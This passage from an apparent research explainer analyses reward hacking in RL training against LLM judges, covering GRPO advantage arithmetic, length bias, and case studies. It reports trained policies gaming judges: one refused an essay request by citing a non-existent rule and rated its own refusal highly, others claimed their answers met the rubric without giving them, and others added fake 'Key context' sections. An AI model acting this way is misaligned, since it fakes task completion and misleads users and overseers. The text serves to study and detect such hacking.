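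Giving a worse answer a bonus for its headings also changes the advantages of rollouts that the judge graded correctly. The bonus raises the group mean by 0.125 and reduces the standard deviation from 0.25 to about 0.15. The advantage of the rollout that scored 0.6 falls from +0.20 to −0.51, so training now discourages that answer instead of reinforcing it. The advantage of the rollout that scored 0.5 falls from −0.20 to −1.18, so training discourages it more strongly.

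A bias of this kind doesn't always win. Whether the policy moves towards the feature depends on how the scores vary with it across the group:

$$\operatorname{cov}(r,f) = \operatorname{cov}(q,f) + w\operatorname{var}(f) + \operatorname{cov}(\epsilon,f).$$

The last term averages to zero if the noise is independent of the feature. If padding lowers an answer's true quality by 0.1 and the judge's score reflects this but adds a bonus of 0.05 for length, the sum is still negative and the policy learns to pad less. With a bonus of 0.2, it learns to pad more. If no rollout has the feature, both terms are zero and the policy cannot learn to exploit the bonus.

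Wang and colleagues ran something close to this experiment. They added a bonus of 0.5 to a judge's score whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO. In six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it fell or levelled off. They found no hacking in the other two, and suspect that the rewarded behaviour was too rare in those datasets for the policy to find it in the time available, which is what the formula would predict.

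Arithmetic on a group's scores can't separate $q_i$ from $w f_i$. Separating them requires evidence from outside the judge, such as whether the reasoning helps a second model solve the problem. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) builds this measure into the reward.

### How the division magnifies a small bias

Suppose a judge gives four equally good rollouts the same score, except that it adds 0.02 to one for a confident tone. That rollout's score is 0.015 above the group mean, and the other three are each 0.005 below it. The standard deviation is about 0.00866, so the favoured rollout's advantage is 0.015 / 0.00866, or about 1.73. If the bonus were 0.5 instead, the deviation and the standard deviation would both be 25 times as large, so the advantage would still be about 1.73.

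This happens because the division sets the root-mean-square advantage to 1 in every group, however small the differences between the scores. When real differences in quality are large, they use up most of that fixed amount. A bonus of 0.02 to the worst of the rollouts with scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 changes its advantage only from −1.40 to −1.38. When the rollouts are equally good, nothing competes with the bias. In a group of eight, a lone favoured rollout gets 2.65, and the figure keeps growing with the square root of $G-1$. (The same arithmetic makes a successful exploit especially valuable on hard prompts, where the other rollouts all fail.)

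The constant in the denominator offers little protection. At 0.0001, it would lower the advantage in the example from 1.73 to 1.71.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, describes a reward based on the share of human responders who had named the recommended item. If only one of 40 people named an item and one list in the group includes it, that item earns the same advantage as one that all 40 people named. In one run with a 3-billion-parameter model, this reward made training diverge, with the KL divergence from the starting model rising from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. A different model trained normally once the researchers had added a control on length, and scaling by each group's standard deviation helped in that case. The paper therefore treats this magnification of a single vote as a worst case, not a typical outcome.

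Dividing by the group's standard deviation does limited harm when rewards are 0 or 1. In a group of eight with at least one success and one failure, the standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.50, so the division can change the relative weight of groups by a factor of at most about 1.5.

#### When every score is the same

If the judge gives every rollout in the group the same score, each deviation is zero and so is the standard deviation. The small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero, so the formula gives zero for every rollout. The group then affects the policy only through the KL penalty, if there is one. The policy therefore learns nothing, good or bad, from a judge that gives 9 to everything, even though the average reward in the log looks perfect.

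A judge that gives almost the same score to everything is more dangerous. Expected scores rarely tie exactly. Four answers that would all have received a 9 might get 8.97, 8.97, 8.97 and 8.99, and dividing by the group's standard deviation then gives the last one an advantage of 1.73. Some training recipes, notably DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization), discard groups with a standard deviation of zero and sample more prompts, but that filter would miss this group because its standard deviation is slightly above zero.

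Bay and Yearick used the recorded success rates of about 215,600 mathematics problems in the Big-Math dataset to calculate that eight attempts at a problem would be all correct or all wrong 44% of the time. A correctness checker gives every attempt in such a group the same score, so the advantages are all zero. If a judge's fractional score replaced or supplemented the checker, most of these groups would produce full-sized advantages based on whatever the judge responds to apart from correctness. Some of that could be real quality, such as clearer reasoning, and some of it would be bias.

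#### Would it help to drop the division?

Dropping the division stops the judge's bias from being magnified but does not remove it. In the group of four, a bonus of 0.02 then gives an advantage of 0.015, and a bonus of 0.5 gives 0.375.

Removing the division by the standard deviation $\sigma$ weakens the signal from hard prompts. For rewards of 0 and 1, Bay and Yearick prove that the size of a group's update is proportional to $\sigma$ with the division and to $\sigma^2$ without it. With the division, a hard prompt on which one rollout in eight succeeds gets an update 66% as large as a prompt on which four do, for the same contrast between right and wrong rollouts. Without the division, its update is only 44% as large. On Big-Math, the division raises the share of the training signal from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*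 (2026) adds that removing the normalisation makes the gradient estimates more variable.

Dividing by the standard deviation also does not correct errors that come from comparing rollouts in small groups. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that these errors exist even when the rewards are correct. Suppose the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, and the training code keeps only groups with at least one success and one failure. A group of eight that passes this filter has a mean reward of at least 0.125, well above the true success rate of 0.05, so the comparison understates how much better than usual a correct answer is. The paper proves that the division rescales this error without removing it.

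### A tic in every rollout

Suppose that the judge slightly favours answers that begin with a summary of the question, and that eight rollouts are otherwise equally good. The advantages depend on how many of them have the summary:

| Rollouts with the summary | Advantage with it | Advantage without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
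| 8 of 8 | 0 | no such rollout |

The policy first gets a strong push towards the rare rollout that has the summary, and later an equally strong push away from the rare rollout that doesn't. Once all eight rollouts have it, $f_i - \bar f$ is zero and the feature gets no further reinforcement.

The update doesn't discourage the summary either. It discourages a feature only when rollouts with it score below rollouts without it, and every rollout now includes the summary. The summary can therefore remain as a habit after the judge has stopped influencing it, even if a developer changes the judge to ignore it. A judge that penalised the summary would have no effect on it until the policy happened to sample an answer without one. A KL penalty could slowly pull the policy back towards its original style, but some of the runs described earlier didn't use one.

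### Noise averages out and bias adds up

Random judge errors, such as scoring one answer 0.1 too high and the next 0.1 too low, also give the policy misleading advantages. Over thousands of groups, however, independent errors mostly cancel, so their total effect grows only with the square root of the number of groups. A bias pushes the policy in the same direction each time, and its total effect grows in proportion to the number of groups.

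As a simplified example, suppose that in each group, bias adds 0.02 in favour of longer answers and noise adds a random amount, typically about 0.2 in either direction. After 100 groups, the bias totals 2 and the noise typically totals about 2 in either direction. After 10,000 groups, the bias totals 200 and the noise about 20. A bias that is hard to detect in a small sample of grades can therefore outweigh the noise over a long training run.

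Noise still increases the standard deviation, which shrinks the part of each advantage that reflects real quality. If the noise varies as much as the quality does, that part shrinks by roughly 30%. On prompts where the rewards hardly differ, dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies noise, just as it magnifies bias. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower limit on the error in a prompt's estimated gradient, and this limit is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards. Halving the standard deviation of the rewards, with the same amount of noise, quadruples the limit.

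Rerunning the same judge on a response is a poor way to tell noise from bias. The judges in Yang and colleagues' audit nearly always repeated their mistakes. But a mistake that recurs on one response may be unrelated to the mistakes on other responses, and such mistakes can still average out across many rollouts. An error accumulates when it is correlated with a feature the policy can reproduce.

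### Length growth that doesn't come from the judge

Longer answers are the best-known symptom of a biased judge, but GRPO can affect length even when every reward is correct. This happens because the original version of GRPO, after computing the advantage, averages each rollout's loss over its tokens, so each token receives the advantage divided by the rollout's length.

If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, and one is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000, each token of the short answer receives −0.01 and each token of the long one −0.001. The update therefore discourages the long answer's tokens much less. For right answers, the tokens of a short answer get the larger reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed this out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which drops the division by the standard deviation and divides by a constant,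 such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of by length.

They tested it by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a program that checked the final answer. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had almost stopped improving. Under Dr. GRPO, responses did not keep getting longer, and wrong answers on five mathematics benchmarks were much shorter, with no loss of accuracy. No judge was involved, so judge bias can't explain the difference. They also found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, some of which predate GRPO.

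*RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives the same explanation. In its experiments, a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it learned from both right and wrong answers than when it learned only from right ones. This is consistent with diluted penalties causing the extra length.

#### How large is the effect?

Papers from 2026 disagree about this. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) accepts the arithmetic but calls the effect in GRPO "not very significant", because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance within a step. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm that clips whole responses instead of single tokens.

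Two small measurements suggest the opposite, though neither is strong evidence. On the first 100 problems of the GSM8K test set, *R²PO* (2026) reports that GRPO lengthened wrong answers from an average of 281 tokens to 295, while correct answers stayed at 212. This was after only 100 training steps, and a few unusually long answers could account for the 14-token increase. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers were longer than correct ones in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with per-response averaging. But hard problems tend to produce answers that are both long and wrong, whatever the algorithm.

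*Cliff* (2026) makes the most direct objection. It derives the net pressure that a group puts on length and concludes that GRPO lengthens responses only when right answers are already longer than wrong ones. On this view, GRPO is a "faithful amplifier" of the link between length and correctness in the policy's own samples, and the policy cannot exploit length.

The two arguments are compatible because they make different comparisons. Dr. GRPO's is about which wrong answers the update discourages least, while *Cliff*'s is about whether the right answers in a group are longer than the wrong ones. *Cliff*'s reassurance also depends on the reward being correct. The advantage reflects the score, whatever the score measures, so with a judge it matters whether high-scoring rollouts are longer than low-scoring ones. A judge with a length bias makes them longer, and GRPO then amplifies the bias.

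In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), training Qwen3-8B for chat with standard GRPO doubled the average response length on a set of difficult user requests, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Its authors attribute the growth to a length bias in the reward. Dr. GRPO's change to the averaging would probably not fix this. Among high-scoring rollouts, per-response averaging gives each token in the shorter ones more weight in the update, which slightly offsets the judge's preference for length, and Dr. GRPO would remove that offset.

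#### Other ways to average

Dividing by length can also make a verbal tic more or less likely for reasons unrelated to its merit. The advantages in a group sum to zero, but Fontana and colleagues show that when all the rollouts open with the same words, the pushes on those words cancel only if each rollout has equal weight per token. Suppose that two answers begin with the same stock phrase, one with an advantage of +1 and a length of 100 tokens, the other with −1 and 200 tokens. Each token of the phrase receives a net push of 1/100 − 1/200 = +0.005, so the policy becomes slightly more likely to use the phrase. If the better answer were the longer one, the push would be −0.005 and the phrase would become slightly less likely.

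DAPO avoids the unequal weights by dividing by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token counts the same. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) points out that this creates a different imbalance. If the wrong answers are on average twice as long as the right ones, the total push away from wrong answers grows relative to the push towards right ones. The paper concludes that neither way of averaging is fully satisfactory.

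A longer average response could therefore come from either the judge's length bias or per-response averaging. Per-response averaging mainly weakens the penalty on long answers with low scores, while a length bias gives long answers high scores. Looking at the lengths of high-scoring and low-scoring rollouts separately helps distinguish the two.

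## What happens to style and length when a policy is trained against a judge?

A judge's bias can remain after group normalisation and still have no effect, because the policy has to produce the favoured feature before an update can reinforce it. This is one reason training runs differ so much. Some policies converge on a distinctive format or phrase while the judge's scores rise sharply, others trained with the same judge never do, and at least one wrote shorter answers as training went on.

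### One run out of sixteen

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an exploit discovered by accident. Su wanted models to admit when a question has no answer but stay good at mathematics and general knowledge, and trained four starting models with four reward mixtures each, for a total of 16 GRPO runs. In 12 of the runs, GPT-4o graded answers to HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles. GPT-4o was given the correct answer, and a rollout earned 1 if GPT-4o graded it correct and 0 otherwise.

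Fifteen runs looked normal. The other one trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on HotpotQA alone. Su tracked the model's progress on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions not in the training data, again with GPT-4o as the judge. For about 400 steps, GPT-4o accepted roughly 5% of the SimpleQA answers. Over the next few hundred steps, that rate climbed to about 95%, and the rate on HotpotQA climbed from about 30% to about 95%.

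Training on one set of questions is unlikely to teach a small model the answers to another, so Su checked whether each response contained the reference answer or its main words. GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the fully trained model's responses to a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions, but only 6.7% of the responses contained the reference answer. (The post's opening summary gives 6.7% as a share of the accepted responses, but its table shows that it is a share of all responses.) GPT-4o therefore accepted about 47 responses, about 40 of which lacked the reference answer. By this check, the judge's false-positive rate was about 29%, compared with less than 1% on the starting model's responses. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o accepted 50.7% of the responses, and 16.0% of all responses contained the reference answer.

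Word matching can miss a correct answer that the model phrased differently. This is unlikely to explain such a large gap, though, because word matching marked slightly more of the starting model's answers correct than GPT-4o did.

Su doesn't explain why the training curve peaked at about 95% but the final figure was 31.3%. The acceptance rate may have fallen after the peak, or the two evaluations may have used different settings. The final figure is safer to rely on because it comes with a check against the reference answers.

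#### What the policy had learned

On HotpotQA, 59% of the exploiting policy's responses contained Markdown headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% contained an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 13%. Its responses also had more bold text and bullet points, and they were much longer.

GPT-4o graded consistently. Su had it grade the same SimpleQA responses five times, and it accepted between 32.0% and 34.0% each time. At least 95% of the responses got the same grade in all five rounds, so regrading would not have exposed the problem.

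Group normalisation may partly explain why the change was so sudden. On a question that the policy can't answer, the first wrong rollout that the judge accepts is the only success in its group, so it gets a large advantage. Its headings then become more common in later groups, which leads the judge to accept more rollouts.

#### Was the formatting responsible?

Su tested this by having GPT-4o add headings, bullets and structure to existing responses without changing the answers, and then grade them again. Su repeated the test with a second reformatter, labelled GPT-5 in the post. The figures below are the shares of responses that GPT-4o accepted.

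| Qwen3-4B trained on | Question set | Original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| A mixture of tasks | SimpleQA | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
| HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Nothing further | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| A mixture of tasks | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

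Responses from models that had not found the exploit gained 7 to 13 points when GPT-4o reformatted them and 12 to 17 when GPT-5 did. The exploiting model's responses lost a little in three of the four comparisons. Su concludes that this model was already close to the style GPT-4o rated highest, so any change tended to lower its score. This doesn't explain the fourth comparison, in which the exploiting model gained 10 points on SimpleQA after GPT-4o's reformatting, almost as much as the other models.

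A more serious weakness of the test is that GPT-4o and GPT-5 know far more facts than a 4-billion-parameter model, so either could have corrected an answer or added a relevant fact while reformatting it. Su doesn't report how many of the reformatted responses contained the reference answer, which would have shown whether this happened. Soumik had also found GPT-4o to be nearly neutral between identical answers with and without Markdown, although that test asked for a preference between two answers and this one asked for a verdict on a single answer.

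Even if the test is sound, it suggests that formatting was only part of the exploit. Reformatting raised the starting model's acceptance rate on SimpleQA by 12 to 15 points, while training raised it by 26. The invented context might account for some of the difference, since a plausible explanation makes many judges more lenient. Removing only the headings from the exploiting model's responses, and then only the invented context, would show how much each contributed.

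#### A shorter judge prompt

The original judge prompt, taken from OpenAI's SimpleQA evaluation, was long, with worked examples and detailed rules for cases such as hedging and spelling mistakes. Su replaced it with a five-line prompt for checking only whether the predicted answer means the same as the correct one, and set the judge's sampling temperature to 0 so that its verdicts would vary less. Su then trained many more models and saw no further reward hacking.

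This is encouraging but weak evidence for the shorter prompt. The long prompt led to an exploit in only one of its 12 runs. If each run has a one in 12 chance of producing an exploit, another 12 would all look normal about 35% of the time even with the judge unchanged. Su doesn't report repeating the exploited run with either prompt. The case rests on that one run, described in a blog post, but it shows that a judge given the correct answer can still accept wrong ones.

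### Judges trained to imitate a stronger judge

In the experiment used earlier to illustrate the training loop, Liu and colleagues varied the judge. Their stronger judge, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, graded about 164,000 responses, and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to imitate the grades. Some learned to give a grade immediately. Others first learned to reproduce the stronger judge's written reasoning along with its grade, and were then rewarded through reinforcement learning for matching its grades.

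At intervals during the 1,200 training steps, each policy answered 1,000 new instructions, and both the training judge and the stronger judge graded the answers. Liu and colleagues counted it as reward hacking if the training judge's scores rose while the stronger judge's fell.

#### Judges that grade without reasoning

Larger non-reasoning judges generally delayed the reward hacking described earlier, and the policies trained against them reached higher peak scores from the stronger judge before declining. But none of these judges, including the one with 14 billion parameters, prevented the hacking.

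Two common remedies also failed. One gave the 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric that the stronger judge had written for each instruction, and the other added a KL penalty on drift from the starting model. Liu and colleagues tried penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 when training Llama-3.1-8B, and the stronger judge's scores showed similar reward hacking at every weight. The penalty applies to good and bad changes alike, so it can limit how far the policy moves without making the judge's preferences more accurate.

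#### Judges that reason first

When policies were trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, their scores from the stronger judge kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Policies trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached a higher peak than those trained with a non-reasoning judge of the same size, but their scores then declined.

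The judges' accuracy before training would not have predicted these results. The table sets each judge's agreement with the stronger judge on a fixed test set beside the stronger judge's evaluation of the trained policies.

| Judge used in training | Agreement | Stronger judge's scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
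| 4B, reasoning, never shown the stronger judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, taught the stronger judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, taught the stronger judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

The two 4-billion-parameter judges differ by less than a point in how often they agree with the stronger judge, yet the policies trained against them ended up at opposite extremes. The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the stronger judge more often than either of them and still led to reward hacking.

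Reward hacking was also more severe when Liu and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter judge to reason in about 43 tokens instead of about 980. With about 200 tokens, the results were in between. An original Qwen3-4B, not fine-tuned on the stronger judge's grades, soon gave higher scores to the policies trained against it, but their scores from the stronger judge improved little.

#### Why the high scores were misleading

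Liu and colleagues read the responses of one of the most successful policies, a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and found that it had stopped doing the task. When asked for an essay of at least 350 words about personal habits, it refused, cited a non-existent rule against such requests and assessed its own refusal favourably. It used this strategy consistently across the about 100 responses they inspected. In the example they print, the stronger judge treated the invented rule as real and gave the refusal 9 out of 9.

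The judge prompt's rule against score-seeking responses didn't prevent this strategy. Liu and colleagues rewrote the prompt several times and added rules against the strategy, but the stronger judge still didn't detect it.

The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's response with a baseline response, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. That policy had learned a related strategy, which included adding requirements the user had not set and then meeting them. The policies that started from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B scored lower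 on the benchmark.

Length and formatting explain little of this success. The Arena-Hard scores above are already statistically adjusted for both. Without the adjustment, the pairwise-trained policy scored 99.2% and 97.2%, so the adjustment removed 8 to 11 points and left most of the advantage. It raised the first policy's scores by 4 to 5 points. A developer who corrected only for length and Markdown would therefore have missed the main problem.

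The two kinds of judge probably differed because the reasoning judges had learned how the stronger judge reached its grades, including its tendency to accept claims about the rules. An exploit that worked on them therefore worked on it too. The non-reasoning judges had copied only the grades, so they probably had weaknesses that the stronger judge didn't share. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits their finding that the smaller judges had to learn from the stronger judge's reasoning. Either way, the stronger judge could reveal reward hacking only when the exploit didn't also work on it. The study had no human ratings to show whether any of the policies had improved before they found the exploit.

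### Responses that praise themselves

Self-praise also appeared in a run with a more detailed rubric. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on science questions with GRPO, using Qwen3-32B as the judge. It compared two ways of preparing the policy before GRPO. In one, the policy learned to imitate responses that a larger model had written while it could see the rubric. In the other, the policy wrote its own responses and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each next token.

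By step 600, the first policy often described its answer instead of giving it. When asked to derive a formula in statistical physics, it wrote that the derivation was complete, factual and at least 7,000 words long, and that it met the rubric criteria. The judge gave this response a perfect 1.000. The second policy's response to the same question contained equations and scored 0.648.

A search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of the first policy's responses and 1.7% of the second's. The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, instructing it not to give credit for claims of correctness or compliance alone. The second policy's average score fell only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.889, but the first's fell from 0.830 to 0.404, which means about half of its score had come from such claims.

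It isn't clear why one added instruction worked here when several rewrites failed for Liu and colleagues. A rubric lists specific content for the judge to look for, which may make an empty claim easier to detect. The instruction was also added after training, so the policy could not have adapted to it.

The contrast between the two policies suggests that a policy's starting point affects which exploit it learns. Wang, Shi and colleagues point out that the first policy had learned from responses written to satisfy a rubric. If some of those responses included remarks about their own compliance, the policy would have had this habit before reinforcement learning began, and the judge could then have rewarded it.

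### OpenAI's goblins

Some habits that a reward encourages are harmless stylistic tics, meaning recurring phrases or formats that add nothing to the content. The best-documented example comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The words usually appeared in metaphors and became more frequent with later models.

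The first clue was that mentions of goblins were concentrated in the "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT then offered. This personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT's output.

OpenAI then compared responses that the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with the creature words and some without. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the reward intended to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses with creature words higher. However, the responses could differ in more than those words. One that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the word itself raised the score. This makes little difference to the policy, because the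 update reinforces the word either way.

OpenAI doesn't say whether a language-model judge or a scalar reward model produced this reward, but a biased score from either could reinforce the tic.

#### Why the habit outlived the reward

Training applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without that prompt. The model's responses also went back into the data for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

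OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training before these changes. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool, telling the model to avoid them.

### Do responses always get longer?

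Several developers and researchers have seen response length grow with a judge's reward. *RLAR* (2026), which tests a system that selects from several kinds of reward, reports that models trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote responses 30% longer than models trained partly on rule-based rewards. This comparison is more informative than a rise in length within a single run, because GRPO's per-response averaging can lengthen wrong answers whatever the reward. But it doesn't measure how much of the extra text was padding.

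The Chinese AI company MiniMax found that the judges it used to train a large reasoning model were biased towards longer responses, even when a shorter one might have been better (*MiniMax-M1*, 2025). The company trained the judges on responses of many different lengths and added examples designed to expose the bias, but judges that seemed sound beforehand often still rewarded length once the model's training began. It therefore watched for responses getting longer without improving on the tasks, and adjusted the judge when this happened. The report doesn't give figures for the growth in length or for how well the adjustments worked.

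Extra length can take several forms. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), policies learned to write the next turn of a conversation, and a 3-billion-parameter judge rewarded long monologues, repeated reassurance and unnecessary questions. Some policies put several alternative replies in brackets, presumably so that at least one would score well. A length-based reward removed some of this behaviour but introduced other exploits. All the exploits were less effective on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that had not served as a judge in training.

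Training against a judge doesn't always make responses longer. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a run that used a rubric judge to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to follow detailed instructions. The model's average score on held-out prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while its average response shrank by 33%, from 1,097 to 733 tokens. The experiment was small, with 402 prompts in total, and the held-out prompts were also used to choose the best version of the model. That choice slightly inflates the gain in score but is unlikely to explain the drop in length.

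The criteria probably explain much of the difference. A judge that checks whether a response followed precise instructions is unlikely to reward extra paragraphs, and may mark them down if they break an instruction. Many rubrics instead reward a response for including particular things. Such criteria carry 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines, and a long, heavily formatted response can satisfy many of them. A policy can also make its wrong answers more convincing without making them longer, so a stable length is limited reassurance.

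## Can reasoning become more convincing without becoming more correct?

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the trick that fooled the judge used in training also fooled the stronger judge. Arithmetic problems avoid this difficulty because a program can check the final answer. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, C. Zhou (2026) trained a policy on such problems. The policy learned to convince its judge far more often but did not solve any more problems.

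### Zhou's self-play experiment

The problems came from GSM8K. In the main runs, Qwen3-4B both wrote and judged the answers, an arrangement known as self-play. The reference-free judge received only the question, the final answer and a short reasoning trace, and scored the final answer's correctness from 0 to 1. Zhou counted a score of 0.5 or more as acceptance.

The training method was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), not GRPO. In each of two rounds, the policy sampled four answers to each of 128 questions, and the training code paired an answer that the judge accepted with one that it rejected. DPO makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. As in a GRPO group of two, only which answer won matters, and the policy learns nothing from a question if the judge accepts all four answers.

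Zhou also turned off the policy's thinking mode and required it to return only a final answer and a trace in a fixed format. This kept its accuracy at about 20%, although the same model solves about 93% of these problems when it can work through them. The low accuracy meant there were many wrong answers the judge could accept.

Zhou measured correctness with a hidden anchor, a check used only for auditing. For 1,319 separate test questions, a program compared the policy's final answers with the dataset's reference answers. The reference answers never appeared in a prompt or affected the reward, so neither the judge nor the policy could adapt to them.

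Averaged over three runs, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. In a control experiment, Zhou used the exact-match check as the reward instead of the judge's verdict, and the inflation disappeared. The inflation therefore came from the judge's grades, not from DPO itself.

Accuracy didn't improve in the control either. Zhou takes this to mean that the policy's own ability limits what it can learn from any reward, but each round had at most 96 update steps, and the answer format left little room to reason. The experiment is good evidence that a policy can learn to be convincing, but it can't show how much mathematics the policy would have learned from a better judge.

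The wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter on average, so a developer watching for growing responses would have seen nothing unusual. A length penalty would, if anything, have favoured these answers.

### The judge–truth gap

The judge–truth gap is the judge's acceptance rate minus the true accuracy on the same responses. In Zhou's main runs it grew from about 0.52 to 0.74, so most of the final gap existed before training began.

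Let $p$ be the accuracy, FPR the judge's false-positive rate, and FNR the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge accepts $p(1-\text{FNR})$ of all responses because they are right and it recognises them, and another $(1-p)\,\text{FPR}$ that are wrong. Subtracting $p$ from the total gives

$$\text{gap} = (1-p)\,\text{FPR} - p\,\text{FNR}.$$

The gap between judged and true accuracy is largest when the judge accepts every answer (FPR = 1, FNR = 0), so it can never exceed $1-p$, where $p$ is the policy's true accuracy. Judged accuracy can exceed true accuracy by at most 5 percentage points for a policy that is right 95% of the time, but by up to 80 points for one that is right 20% of the time.

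Zhou repeated the experiment with four sizes of Qwen3, each judging its own answers, and audited them on 128 test questions:

| Model | FPR before training | Accuracy after | Acceptance after | Gap after | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.673 | 0.159 | 0.794 | 0.635 | 0.841 |
| 4B | 0.652 | 0.299 | 0.909 | 0.609 | 0.701 |
| 8B | 0.441 | 0.331 | 0.951 | 0.620 | 0.669 |
| 14B | 0.608 | 0.391 | 0.922 | 0.531 | 0.609 |

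The judge accepted about 89% of the trained 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers, which contributes 0.701 × 0.89, or about 0.624, to the gap. The measured gap is 0.609, so correct answers that the judge rejected must account for the 0.015 difference. Dividing 0.015 by the model's accuracy of 0.299 gives an FNR of about 5%.

The 8-billion-parameter judge had the lowest false-positive rate before training and so looked the safest, but its gap ended closest to the ceiling. A gap of 0.620 means that it accepted at least 93% of the wrong answers, even if it rejected no correct ones.

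The ceiling is an identity, so no experiment could violate it, although Zhou describes it as a falsifiable bound that predicts which training runs are at risk. Experiments can measure how close a run gets to the ceiling.

The formula also shows why developers should track the two error rates separately. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such verifiers, cites a language-model verifier with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on a set of mathematics problems. If those rates stayed fixed, the verifier would overstate a policy's accuracy by 24 points when the true figure was 20%, and understate it by 6 points when the true figure was 80%. At a true accuracy of about 67%, the errors would cancel, even though the verifier still accepted a third of the wrong answers. Another verifier in the review had the opposite pattern, accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers but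 rejecting 39.2% of correct ones.

### Does it happen in other models and tasks?

Zhou ran the same loop with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, using five random seeds. In three runs, acceptance rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while accuracy stayed near 24%. In the other two, acceptance ended at 60% and 64%, slightly below its starting level. With the same model, judge and training method, whether the policy learns to exploit the judge can therefore depend on which answers it happens to sample.

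The three exploiting Gemma runs produced longer answers, unlike the Qwen ones. The share of answers that hit the 2,048-token limit rose from 14% to 40–44%, compared with 12% and 23% in the two clean runs. An alarm based on length would have detected the exploit in Gemma but not in Qwen.

#### Code and competition mathematics

The main experiment suppressed reasoning, which is an obvious reason to doubt that its results apply to ordinary training. Zhou's test on code let the model reason freely, but it involved no training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems, and hidden unit tests served as the anchor. The judge then selected the program it rated highest for each problem. This procedure, called best-of-N selection, imitates mild optimisation against the judge.

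The gap rose from 0.20 with one program per problem to 0.588 when the judge chose among 16, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. The gap also depended heavily on the judge's instructions. When Llama-3.1-8B judged the same programs, the gap was −0.106 with a strict prompt and +0.722 with a lenient one.

A smaller test used 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with Ministral-3-8B judging its own attempts. The gap reached 0.348 with 16 attempts per problem. That figure is unreliable because almost a third of the attempts had no readable final answer, but the gap for single attempts was still positive when Zhou counted all unreadable or unfinished attempts as rejected.

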